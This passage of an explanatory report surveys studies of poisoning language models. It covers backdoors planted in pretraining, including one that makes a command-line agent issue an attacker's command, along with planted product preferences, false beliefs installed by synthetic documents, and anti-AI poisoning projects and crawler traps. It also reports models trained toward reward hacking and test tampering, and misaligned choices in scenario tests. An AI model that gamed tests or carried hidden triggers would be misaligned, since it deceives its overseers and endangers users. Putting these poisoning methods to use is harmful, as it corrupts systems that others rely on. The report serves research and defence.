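If a poisoning attack needs a fixed share of the corpus, it gets harder as developers train on more data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack needs a fixed number of documents instead. The researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training data.

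These documents also taught the models to output gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger. The researchers measured how much adding the trigger to 300 test prompts raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the output. A rise of 50 means the text is visibly damaged. The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every size by the end of training.

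In the main comparison, the team gave each model 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. Their share of the corpus was therefore:

$$\text{share}=\frac{250\times1{,}680}{20\times\text{parameters}}$$

The top of the fraction stays the same while the bottom grows with the model.

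| Parameters | Training tokens | Share planted |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share of planted text in the largest model's training data was about a twentieth of the share in the smallest model's, but the backdoor worked about equally well in both. The team also trained the two smaller models with half and with twice the usual amount of clean text, and the backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of planted documents.

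Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution. The trigger may matter too, because an invented trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus, so clean text doesn't contradict what the model learns about it from the planted documents. If that is the reason, the figure of 250 may not apply to a claim about Boeing, which other text in the corpus could contradict.

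The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the training data for a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. When the team used fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) to add this backdoor to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, it needed between 50 and 90 planted examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

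Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 models through post-training, so the 250-document result shows that a backdoor can form but doesn't show that it would reach users. They did try to remove the German backdoor from a 6.9-billion-parameter model by training it to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. But a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no reason to train against that specific behaviour.

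Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argues that the finding helps attackers less than it might seem, because their main difficulty is getting text into the training data. This argument is reasonable, given Graf and colleagues' estimate that placing 250 comments would take about 190,000 attempts.

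### Preferences between companies

A marketer would rather change what a model writes about a product than make it write gibberish. Graf and colleagues estimated how often planted comments get into a corpus, then trained models to see what such comments would do. The models were small, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter.

The planted texts were short questions and answers that favoured one company in a pair: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. Each poisoned model was trained on texts about one pair. The researchers then tested the models on 20 questions kept out of training, each with two answers that were identical except that the company names were swapped. The score is how often the model assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring the company promoted in the planted texts. A model with no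 preference would score about 50%.

At 1.3 billion parameters, the clean model scored 52.5% and the poisoned ones averaged 71.5%, a shift of 19 points. After instruction tuning, the first step of post-training, the shift was only 2.6 points.

The next table gives the shifts for a 0.1% dose. The last column divides the shift after tuning by the shift before it.

| Parameters | Shift before tuning | Shift after tuning | Share kept |
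|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Larger models generally kept less of the preference. The slight recovery in the last row means little, because each score depends on 20 questions for each of three company pairs, and a difference of a point or two could be chance.

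Graf and colleagues report their doses as shares, but their results before tuning fit a fixed amount of text better. The data for the 709-million model was about eleven times as large as the data for the 65-million model, so a tenth of the dose gave it a similar amount of planted text:

| Planted tokens | Parameters | Dose | Shift before tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
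| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |

Similar amounts of planted text shifted the models' preferences to a similar degree, even though the larger model had read far more clean text, presumably including more about the same companies. This counts against the idea that clean text dilutes the effect of planted text unless the planted text uses an invented trigger. The effect on a preference with no trigger also seems to depend on the amount of planted text rather than its share of the training data, at least until post-training begins.

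The format of the planted text made little difference before tuning but may have mattered afterwards. Some texts labelled the speakers "user" and "assistant", some labelled them "Q" and "A", and some had no labels. The unlabelled texts would be hardest for a developer to filter out, but in the largest model they left no preference after tuning (−0.3 points, compared with +2.2 for the "Q" and "A" texts).

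### A backdoor that survived agent training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They built command-line agents, AI systems that carry out requests by issuing text commands to a computer. The planted documents linked a trigger to one fixed command that would let an attacker run software on the user's machine.

The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, with a 0.1% dose of planted documents. Post-training, which used only clean data, included more than 140,000 example answers, pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

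The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary piece of text that a user's own request might contain. They gave each agent about 1,000 test requests, 32 times each, and checked whether its output contained the command. With the ordinary trigger, the finished agents gave these results:

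| Parameters | Success on a single try | Success at least once in 32 tries | Range over three training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |

The third column is the study's headline measure. If every try had the same chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be:

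$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

For the middle model, with $p=0.109$, this gives about 98%, far above the measured 52%. The agent must have issued the command repeatedly on some requests and never on others. Hu and colleagues chose 32 tries because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable, but the single-try rate is a better guide to the risk in any one request.

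The ranges are also wide. The three runs at 1.7 billion parameters differed only in their random seeds, but one succeeded more than three times as often as another. The average success rate still rose with model size for both triggers. The rare trigger was much weaker, reaching only 10.5% over 32 tries in the largest model.

Clean models never issued the command. Poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of answers when the trigger was absent, and they matched clean models on tests of general ability.

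In the largest model, the backdoor's success over 32 tries averaged 30% after pretraining, before the model had learned the format of the agent's conversations. It rose to 92% after the first step of post-training and barely changed after that.

The team also planted fewer documents, 2,500, in a single run of the largest model with the rare trigger. For 1.4% of requests, the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to produce gibberish, though their documents were longer and the total amount of text was similar. The behaviours and triggers also differed, and Souly and colleagues measured theirs before post-training. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor.

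### Stated rules and imitated dialogues

Hu and colleagues wrote two kinds of planted documents. Some imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others were ordinary technical prose, such as forum answers and records of software changes, which stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command. In the largest model, with the ordinary trigger, the prose succeeded on 92.7% of requests, compared with 3.2% for the imitated conversations.

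This is surprising, because the conversations look more like what an agent does. Hu and colleagues suggest that an imitated conversation teaches a habit of replying in a certain way, which later training on thousands of clean conversations replaces. A stated rule is more like knowledge. Clean training teaches the agent how to issue commands but doesn't contradict the rule, so the agent can apply it in a format that the planted documents never used.

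The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The prose also came in 50 styles and the conversations in only 20, so the greater variety may have helped. Preliminary work from Anthropic gives the explanation some support. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents that only discussed a model's tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks could make the model do so more or less often.

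Imitated conversations can still work for simpler behaviours. Zhang and colleagues used them to plant gibberish that survived post-training. The unlabelled texts that left no trace in Graf and colleagues' largest model were still questions and answers, so their failure doesn't contradict the success of stated rules.

The result is bad news for developers. A filter can look for chat transcripts, which are fairly conspicuous in web pages, but technical prose that states a false rule looks like any other technical prose.

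### How varied documents can install a belief

The idea of stating a rule in many documents came from synthetic document finetuning, a technique that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere use to give models false beliefs. A language model writes thousands of varied texts, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all take a false claim for granted. The researchers then train another model to predict those texts, as if they were ordinary web pages.

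In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models hold such beliefs. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, a finished chat model from Meta, on 40,000 synthetic documents about one false claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They tried 24 claims, including that cakes normally bake at 450°F (about 230°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (about 175°C).

A model might repeat such a claim without using it for anything, so the researchers set tasks in which the claim mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The trained models generally used the false claim in these tasks. They also kept most claims when the researchers told them that part of their training was false, and when another model argued against them over four turns.

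Planting worked less well for implausible claims. After training on documents that gave a false law of gravity, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but it could still identify the error when the researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated the false law. Claims about recent events held up much better. The researchers also looked for a pattern in a smaller model's internal activity that would distinguish planted claims from true ones, and they found one for most claims but not for the most plausible.

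Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was a key reason the claims spread to related questions. Training on paraphrases of a single description worked less well. A likely reason is that a model can learn to predict one repeated passage by memorizing its words, but memorization doesn't help with thousands of different documents that share only a claim, while learning the claim helps the model predict all of them.

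Models abandon false claims from a prompt more easily than ones they learned in training. Slocum and colleagues also put the claims in the model's instructions, using the most convincing of 20 versions. The model used the claims in its tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models specifically to accept facts from a prompt. This worked better than prompting alone, but in long arguments these models still gave up the beliefs more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents per fact. Neither study used retrieved web pages, but the results suggest that a user could argue a model out of a claim it read on a planted page more easily than out of one it learned in training.

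The claim that Halvern, the fictional manufacturer, makes quiet dehumidifiers is plausible, and little other text contradicts it. These results suggest that a model would retain a claim like this. But in the Slocum study, half of all the training documents were about the false claim, 500 times the 0.1% dose by number of documents. The study shows how firmly a planted belief can persist, but not how many web pages it would take to plant one.

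### Why a preference faded and a backdoor grew

The preferences that Graf and colleagues planted had almost disappeared from their larger models after tuning, while the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted became stronger with model size. The doses don't explain this difference. Both teams used 0.1%, and the amounts of planted text in the models closest in size were within a factor of two (52 million and 100 million tokens). Graf and colleagues also gave their larger models more planted text than their smaller ones, while Hu and colleagues gave every size the same amount, so on dose alone the preferences should have been more likely to grow with size.

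The measures explain some of the difference. Counting the backdoor as working if it succeeds at least once in 32 tries makes it look stronger, but its single-try success rate also rose with model size, from 0.7% to 50.9%. Graf and colleagues also used the format of the planted text to test their models before tuning, and a chat format afterwards. That change may explain part of the drop, although it doesn't obviously explain why larger models lost more.

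Overlap with post-training is probably more important, though none of the teams tested this directly. A preference without a trigger affects answers to ordinary questions, and instruction tuning consists largely of ordinary questions with good answers. A model may learn from these to make even-handed comparisons, even if none of them mentions Boeing. A backdoor's trigger hardly ever appears in post-training, so few if any examples correct the model's response to it.

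But a trigger isn't enough to protect a planted behaviour from later training. Safety training removed Zhang and colleagues' backdoor for harmful requests, and training on English answers removed the German one. In both cases, the later training taught the model to do the opposite of the planted behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor is an exception, because it survived even though every clean answer trains the model to write sensibly.

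If overlap is the main reason, a larger model could be more likely to lose a general preference but also more likely to keep a backdoor. It may learn an even-handed style more thoroughly from the same examples, and it may be better at keeping a rare association through training on other things, as Hu and colleagues suggest. Both ideas are conjecture.

The planted texts also differed in variety. Graf and colleagues used 40 short questions and answers for each company pair. Each was about 50 tokens long, so at the 0.1% dose it would have appeared more than 20,000 times in the largest model's training data. Hu and colleagues used about half a million documents, written from 10,000 topics in 50 styles. If planting a belief requires varied texts, Graf and colleagues may have planted only a shallow preference for certain wordings.

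Two other results suggest that general beliefs don't always fade with size. Zhang and colleagues' planted preferences survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. They used 40 questions for each of 100 pairs, which is more variety than Graf and colleagues had. Slocum and colleagues found that planted beliefs were at least as deep in larger models as in smaller ones, but they trained on the false documents last, so no later training could weaken the beliefs.

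A better test would plant a company preference and a triggered command in the same models, using equally varied prose for each, and score single answers before and after the same post-training. If the preference still faded while the command survived, neither the variety of the prose nor the way the effects were measured could explain the difference.

### The largest deployed models

The largest model that any of these four teams pretrained on planted text had 13 billion parameters, and it received no post-training. The largest model that was also post-trained had 7 billion, and the largest agent had 4 billion. Two of the teams found trends with model size, but neither trend reliably predicts what would happen in a model many times larger. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because success rose with each increase in size and showed no sign of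 levelling off, but they tested only three sizes. The same reasoning applied to Graf and colleagues' results would predict that planted preferences vanish in large models.

The amount of clean data is also far outside the tested range. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about 23 times as large as the largest corpus Souly and colleagues used, and 420,000 planted tokens would make up about 0.000007% of the mix. The number of planted documents needed may stay constant at that scale, but nobody has tested this.

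Commercial training also includes steps that these experiments left out or did only on a small scale. Many developers now add a phase between pretraining and post-training that concentrates on high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues don't know how it would affect a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean web text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

None of the studies found a backdoor or a planted preference in a model that a company had released. That isn't strong evidence that none exists, because the researchers weren't looking for one, and their own poisoned models passed ordinary tests. Someone who doesn't know the trigger would have little chance of finding it by trying prompts.

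Developers could find out more than outsiders can. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several doses. A developer would know each trigger, so it could measure how many documents a backdoor needs at full scale and whether the backdoor survives the company's own post-training.

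## Text written to resist or steer future models

Some people try to shape training data openly, unlike marketers and propagandists, who usually hide the text they plant. Some want to keep AI companies away from their work or make the companies' models worse. Others hope that writing about AI will influence how future models behave.

Zhang and colleagues at CISPA found 3,312 anti-AI actions in posts from 25 Reddit communities. In the communities devoted to arguing about AI, 55.8% of the actions targeted crawlers or training data, mostly by altering images. Only 4.6% involved planting false text or code.

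### Altered images

*Nightshade* (2023) describes a tool for artists who don't want image generators to learn from their work. It changes a picture's pixels so slightly that people hardly notice, but a model trained on the picture learns to connect the caption with the wrong thing. A model trained on enough altered pictures of dogs might produce a cat when asked for a dog. The researchers hoped the threat would encourage developers and artists to negotiate licences.

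In the researchers' own tests, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt the response to one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a public image model. People downloaded the tool 250,000 times in the five days after its release in January 2024, but that doesn't show that any company trained on enough altered images to affect its model. According to Zhang and colleagues, follow-up studies found that such protections weaken when developers adapt their training or enlarge the images first.

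### Traps for crawlers

Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers, appeared in January 2025. Its anonymous developer told Ars Technica (*AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*) that the idea came after Facebook's crawler hit the developer's site more than 30 million times. The aim was to give "teeth" to robots.txt, which a site can't enforce.

The program slowly sends the crawler a page of generated text, with links that lead only to more such pages. It picks each word based on which words tend to follow one another in a sample text, so the phrases sound normal but the passages make no sense. According to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, site owners can use the program to protect their own pages or just to waste AI companies' computing power.

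Zhang and colleagues tested a similar trap called Iocaine. Their crawler finished an ordinary website after 395 requests. In the trap, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. A crawler that limits pages per site would escape, so the trap mainly raises costs for companies that set a high limit or none.

The generated text is unlikely to affect a model. Under 7% of Nepenthes pages passed any of the three text pipelines the team tried, and the only generated page the team found in FineWeb came from Nepenthes.

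Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and carries much of their traffic, offers a milder trap called AI Labyrinth. *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) reports that AI crawlers send Cloudflare more than 50 billion requests a day, just under 1% of all the requests it handles. Blocking a crawler prompts its operator to try another approach, so the Labyrinth adds hidden links that lead to AI-written pages. Any visitor who follows four of them in a row is almost certainly a bot, which helps Cloudflare recognize it elsewhere.

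The decoy pages contain real scientific facts, because Cloudflare did not want to spread misinformation. They are meant to waste a crawler's time without teaching a model anything false. The announcement gives no figures for how much time crawlers lose. Cloudflare still offers the feature, according to its help page *AI Labyrinth*, updated in August 2026.

### Poison Fountain

The Poison Fountain project, which drew press attention in January 2026, says on its website that it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" and that machine intelligence threatens humanity. According to Futurism, an insider told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

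The project runs a server that produces a new piece of faulty text or code for every request. Site owners who support it send AI crawlers to that server or hide links to it in their pages. In a sample of 322 documents, Zhang and colleagues found at least one error in 68%, such as a made-up fact or a program that does the opposite of what it should. They found no errors in the rest, so a model could learn from those documents as it would from ordinary text.

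Filters rarely catch the errors. The faulty code passed a public code pipeline 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for real code. But that pipeline takes its code from public repositories, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code there. The text passed between 0.1% and 50.8% of the time, depending on the pipeline, and the pipelines that rejected it did so because of its format.

Very little of Poison Fountain's text seems to have been collected. Common Crawl stored 14 documents from the project's server in the first half of 2026. That number looks less negligible given that Souly and colleagues installed a backdoor in their models with 250 documents, but those documents all taught the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's errors differ from document to document, so together they are unlikely to teach a model a single false lesson.

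Damaging a model's general ability probably takes far more altered text. *Train in Vain* (2026) altered code so that it still worked but was bad training material, as a way for owners to protect their collections. Models fine-tuned on a collection became clearly worse at programming once about 10% of it was altered. A protest group can't alter that much of the web.

The CISPA study did not include training a model on Poison Fountain's output, so the effect of that output is unknown. The clearest public success of such groups involved search rather than training. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that they once got DuckDuckGo's AI summary to falsely state that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

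The movement may also be smaller than the publicity suggests. The project's developer wrote 53.6% of the posts in its Reddit community and released eleven versions of the generator in five months.

### Consent and collateral damage

The best argument for these tools is that some crawlers ignore a site owner's refusal in robots.txt, and the owner has few other ways to object. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for forum software, follows this reasoning by telling crawlers, by default, to avoid the poisoned pages, so a crawler that obeys never collects them.

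Some traps don't give that warning. When Zhang and colleagues requested robots.txt from Poison Fountain's own server, they got generated text instead of rules. The developer's Nepenthes maze was also open to crawlers. The consent argument doesn't cover these cases, because even a crawler built to obey robots.txt had no rules to follow.

This matters because Common Crawl's archive is public, and a university or small developer may depend on it, while a large company can run its own crawlers and pay for better filters. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says that specialized systems in hospitals and banks often learn from narrower data with fewer checks. A protest aimed at the largest companies could therefore do the most harm to other people.

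The bargaining argument, that poisoning makes licensed data more attractive, depends on developers believing the damage is real. There is little sign so far that they believe this about text. Blocking may give site owners more leverage. By July 2025, more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers, which withholds their work without adding errors to anyone's data.

### Can writing about bad AI produce bad AI?

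A model learns about AI systems from web text, and much of that text describes machines that deceive people or seize power, including science fiction, news and a good deal of AI safety research. The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, which Alex Turner set out in a 2025 essay, is that the model bases its idea of an AI assistant on those descriptions and so becomes misaligned, meaning that it acts against the intentions of its developers and users.

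In the main test, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. One model had ordinary web text. For another, the team removed most discussion of AI, replacing 9.3% of the main pretraining data. Others had ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, about AI systems facing a difficult choice. The AI chose badly in some of these documents and well in others.

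The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could pass on its developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. Another 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

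| Training data | Covered questions | Other questions | Covered questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad AI behaviour added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Bad AI behaviour added only near the end | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Good AI behaviour added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The rise from 45% to 51% is the result most relevant to the hypothesis, but it is weak evidence. A model that chose at random would score 50%, and a model that always picked the first option would too, because the researchers asked every question in both orders. The ordinary model had the strongest tendency to choose by position. The added documents may have done little more than move the model from a slight preference to none. They also had no effect on the other questions.

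The 67% result is more convincing. After only a tenth as much added text, that model preferred the misaligned action, including on questions the documents didn't cover. After post-training, it was still 10 points worse than the ordinary model.

When the same kind of text was present throughout, the model was better than the ordinary one after post-training, at 27% compared with 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has a clear idea of it. They don't have a firm explanation, and they trained each model only once.

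Good examples had a larger and more consistent effect. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Training on them also lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points on average.

But a developer may be able to get similar results without these documents. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had none of them in its training data, yet scored 15% on the covered questions after its own post-training, close to the 13% in the table. It differs from the study's models in many other ways, including its use of reinforcement learning, which the study left out. The safety examples in the study's post-training were also mostly about harmful requests from users, not AI systems that deceive or seek power. And choosing between two written options is very different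 from acting as an agent with real tools.

### Claims about a named model

A year earlier, Hu and colleagues at Anthropic had tested a narrower version of the idea in their work on reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes in tasks. They used a 150-million-token set of documents claiming that Claude often does this and a 92-million-token set claiming that it never does.

In the largest model, the first set raised reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. One of the other models showed no increase with the first set, and another showed no decrease with the second. In a smaller Claude model, the first set also raised attempts to tamper with the tests in programming tasks from 0.02% to 0.09%.

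Realistic post-training brought the tampering back to about zero and removed nearly all of the increase in deception. Some milder effects remained, such as agreeing more often with a user's politics, though these varied with the type of post-training. The researchers call the work preliminary, and they tested each type of post-training separately, so a full production process might remove more.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found that later training can also strengthen an effect. The study added documents about a desired AI character to the training data from the start of pretraining. By the end of pretraining, the models scored only 2.8 points better on misalignment than ordinary models. After post-training designed to tie the assistant to that character, the gap was 18.2 points.

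### Could one writer have this effect?

*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post prompted by the Anthropic result, advises writers against publicly discussing AI threats that are especially novel or catastrophic, but otherwise supports openness.

The experiments used far more text than one person can write. Suppose somebody published a 1,000-word essay about dangerous AI every day for 50 years. At roughly 1,300 tokens each, the essays would come to

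$$365\times50\times1{,}300\approx24\ \text{million tokens}$$

Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly the output of 230 such writers. Reaching 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix would take about 2,500 writers, and every essay would have to pass the filters.

If the amount of text matters more than its share of the training data, as experiments with backdoors and company preferences suggest, the smaller number may be the better guide even for large models. The Anthropic team saw most of the change within about 59 million tokens, which two or three of these writers could produce, but the models were training on nothing else at that stage. Anyone with a language model could also generate that much text cheaply, but would then have to get it into a corpus.

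Fiction seems to be a poor way to steer future models. Tice and colleagues added 5,219 book-length stories with kind and reliable AI characters to training data, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. The stories worked much less well than documents that directly described an AI making high-stakes decisions. This may be because plot and scenery take up much of a story, and because the direct documents were closer to the test questions.

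A single writer may have more influence indirectly, by prompting thousands of others to write about the same idea. Results from the model trained without AI discussion suggest that such writing could matter collectively, although that model's advantage shrank to 4 points after post-training. That is a weak reason to keep quiet about a danger that developers and regulators need to understand. Developers worried about this writing can leave it out of their training data or add better examples, without asking anyone to stop publishing.

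### Who decides what goes in

A developer that adds documents about well-behaved AI to its training data knows what it added and can train a comparison model without them. It can also choose when in training to add them and what post-training follows, both of which made a large difference in these experiments. An outsider who publishes the same documents controls none of this and may never learn whether a model was trained on them.

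Even with good intentions, someone who floods the web with hopeful stories is trying to change a model without its developer's agreement, as Poison Fountain is. A group called Hyperstition was more open. It gave hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI to Tice and colleagues, who could test them before deciding whether they were useful.

Leaving the choice to developers is also risky, because a bad actor could use the same method to align a model with its own values. Users would have trouble finding out which values a company had added.

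## Defences when an answer is composed

A planted page has to get past several defences before it can change an answer. Search companies set rules for publishers, choose which sources to trust and can screen pages for signs of manipulation. The AI system can then limit how much any one page affects the answer, and the user can check the answer.

### Google's spam policy

Google's spam policy lists the practices that can make a website lose its place in search results. Until May 2026 it defined spam as deceiving users or manipulating search systems "into ranking content highly". A revision on 15 May added attempts to manipulate AI responses in Google Search (Schwartz, *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*). PPC Land (2026) points out that the revision clarified that existing rules cover AI answers and did not create new ones.

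Those rules already banned many of the tactics that people use to plant text. Google forbids mass-producing pages to manipulate rankings, hiding text from human readers, spamming forums and adding pages to hacked websites. It forbids giving fake contact details for a real company, which covers the forged support pages in the Dark Sourcery campaign. The fraud rule also bans deliberately false information about a business or service, so Halvern, the fictional dehumidifier maker, probably broke it by publishing an invented noise test. Google would have to find out that the test never took place before it could enforce the rule.

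The policy is less clear about paid praise. It contains no rule against "inauthentic mentions" of products in blogs and forums, although PPC Land describes one. The phrase comes from a guide that Google published the same day, which offers advice to site owners. The policy does ban placing outside content on a trusted website to exploit its ranking, but this ban generally doesn't apply to press release services or forums.

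That rule also has less force in Europe. Since 30 August 2026, penalties that Google's reviewers impose under it have not affected results for users in the European Economic Area. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) says the change followed discussions with the European Commission, which had been investigating the rule under EU competition law for large platforms. Google may instead rank the offending part of a site separately, which should gradually remove the advantage it gets from the rest of the site.

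Google enforces the policy mainly with automated systems, and occasionally releases a "spam update" to improve them. The first update after the clarification ran from 24 to 26 June. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (2026), Google called it a normal update and would not say what share of searches it affected. The update did not target paid links or the misuse of other sites' reputations. Nothing published about it shows whether AI answers became more reliable.

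The next update, in August, is better documented. Seoteric's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026) cites an analysis of 100,000 search terms. During the update, 16.7% of pages that had been in the top ten fell below position 100, compared with 9.2% in an ordinary period of the same length. GSQi's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), by a search consultant, describes four sites that lost heavily, including one that disappeared from the results for more than 200,000 queries. The consultant says such losses can extend to AI Overviews and AI Mode. All four sites had generated pages in bulk, which makes them much easier to spot than the few posts the Fudan team bought from a GEO vendor.

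The policy also has little effect on other companies' products. ChatGPT sometimes uses Google's results, but Chen and Koudas found little overlap between the pages it retrieved and Google's top results.

### China's response to the March broadcast

The day after CCTV showed the Apollo-9 demonstration, China's market regulator promised to investigate the violations the programme exposed. Zhang (2026), in *Chinese Watchdogs Vow to Crack Down on Consumer Rights Breaches*, lists immediate action against food processors, an e-bike company and firms selling treatments to make teenagers taller. The article mentions the manipulation of AI models but does not name any GEO company as being under investigation. The Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报) later reported that the national internet regulator had made "AI data poisoning" a priority in a campaign against misuse of AI.

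Chinese law already gives regulators grounds to act. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, a post on an advertising lawyers' blog, says the Advertising Law bans misleading claims and requires advertisements to be identifiable, while other laws protect fair competition and consumers' right to truthful information. Rules from 2023 also require AI companies to keep their services' output lawful and truthful, so a platform could be liable as well as a seller. The post describes credibility ratings for GEO services and a dedicated legal clause on AI poisoning only as proposals.

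Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor, told the Beijing Youth Daily that the legal test is whether the information is false, and that false praise counts. Fu says there have been few cases because officials lack experience with this kind of marketing. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology adds that evidence is hard to collect. Each article may look like ordinary promotion until someone compares the whole set, and by then the chatbot's answer may have changed.

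The newspaper found that the trade was still operating by late June, and that the broadcast had made more people aware of it. Companies that used to offer to influence models' answers now described their service as "source management" or as making "brand cognition" more accurate. They still demonstrated their success by asking a chatbot about the client before and after the work. The report relies on interviews and gives no sales figures, so it can't show whether the trade grew or shrank. Chatbots also remained vulnerable after the broadcast. In April, Doubao, Kimi and Wenxin all repeated claims planted by the Fudan team.

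### Choosing which sources to trust

A platform can also give less weight to sources that are easy to manipulate. A China Advertising Association official told the Beijing Youth Daily that DeepSeek sorts sources into tiers. The top tier includes government websites, companies' registered websites and central state media. Licensed local and trade media provide supporting evidence, and self-published accounts without a news licence count as high risk. Such a system might explain why DeepSeek cited none of the Fudan team's articles, though the official did not say when DeepSeek began using it.

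Tiers also give sellers a reason to pay for better placements. One GEO company told the newspaper that it already buys space on news websites because models give established media more weight. It uses self-published accounts when it wants to publish a lot of text cheaply or when a news site would reject the text.

Blocking open platforms altogether would remove a lot of honest material. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025) found that about 30% of citations in AI answers went to sources where anyone can publish after registering, such as Reddit, X and personal blogs. The Cornell team tested such a block but did not establish how much it would lower the quality of reports.

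Preferring official websites has a different weakness, because fraudsters can plant files there, as they did in the Dark Sourcery campaign.

Reliability ratings leave many sites out. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that Perplexity cited the largest share of highly credible sources and Qwen Chat the largest share of unrated ones. An unrated site may be unreliable, or just new, small or in a language the raters don't cover. If a search system treats unrated sites as bad, it keeps an honest new rival of Halvern's out of its answers, but if it treats them as neutral, a banned seller can start again under a new domain.

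Stricter selection would also concentrate influence further. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that four AI search engines already drew disproportionately on a few websites. Citation patterns can also change quickly. The marketing agency Seer Interactive found that Gemini's citations of "best of" lists fell by 40% within about a month. Editorial sites lost most. Medium's citation rate fell from 12.3% to 2.2%, and Forbes's fell from 8.8% to 1.8%. The drop came before Google's May clarification, and its cause is unknown. If Gemini was changed to avoid lists in which companies rank themselves first, it seems to have dropped many independent lists as well.

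Some Chinese journalists and academics want the government to publish a whitelist of sources for AI models to favour, similar to its existing list of approved news outlets. A whitelist would make planting much harder, but it would also let the government choose which sources shape answers about its own conduct. Li and colleagues have shown that state media articles can shift a model's answers. Established media would benefit commercially, as an executive at People's Daily Online acknowledged when he told the newspaper that the March broadcast was good news for them.

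### Detecting optimized pages

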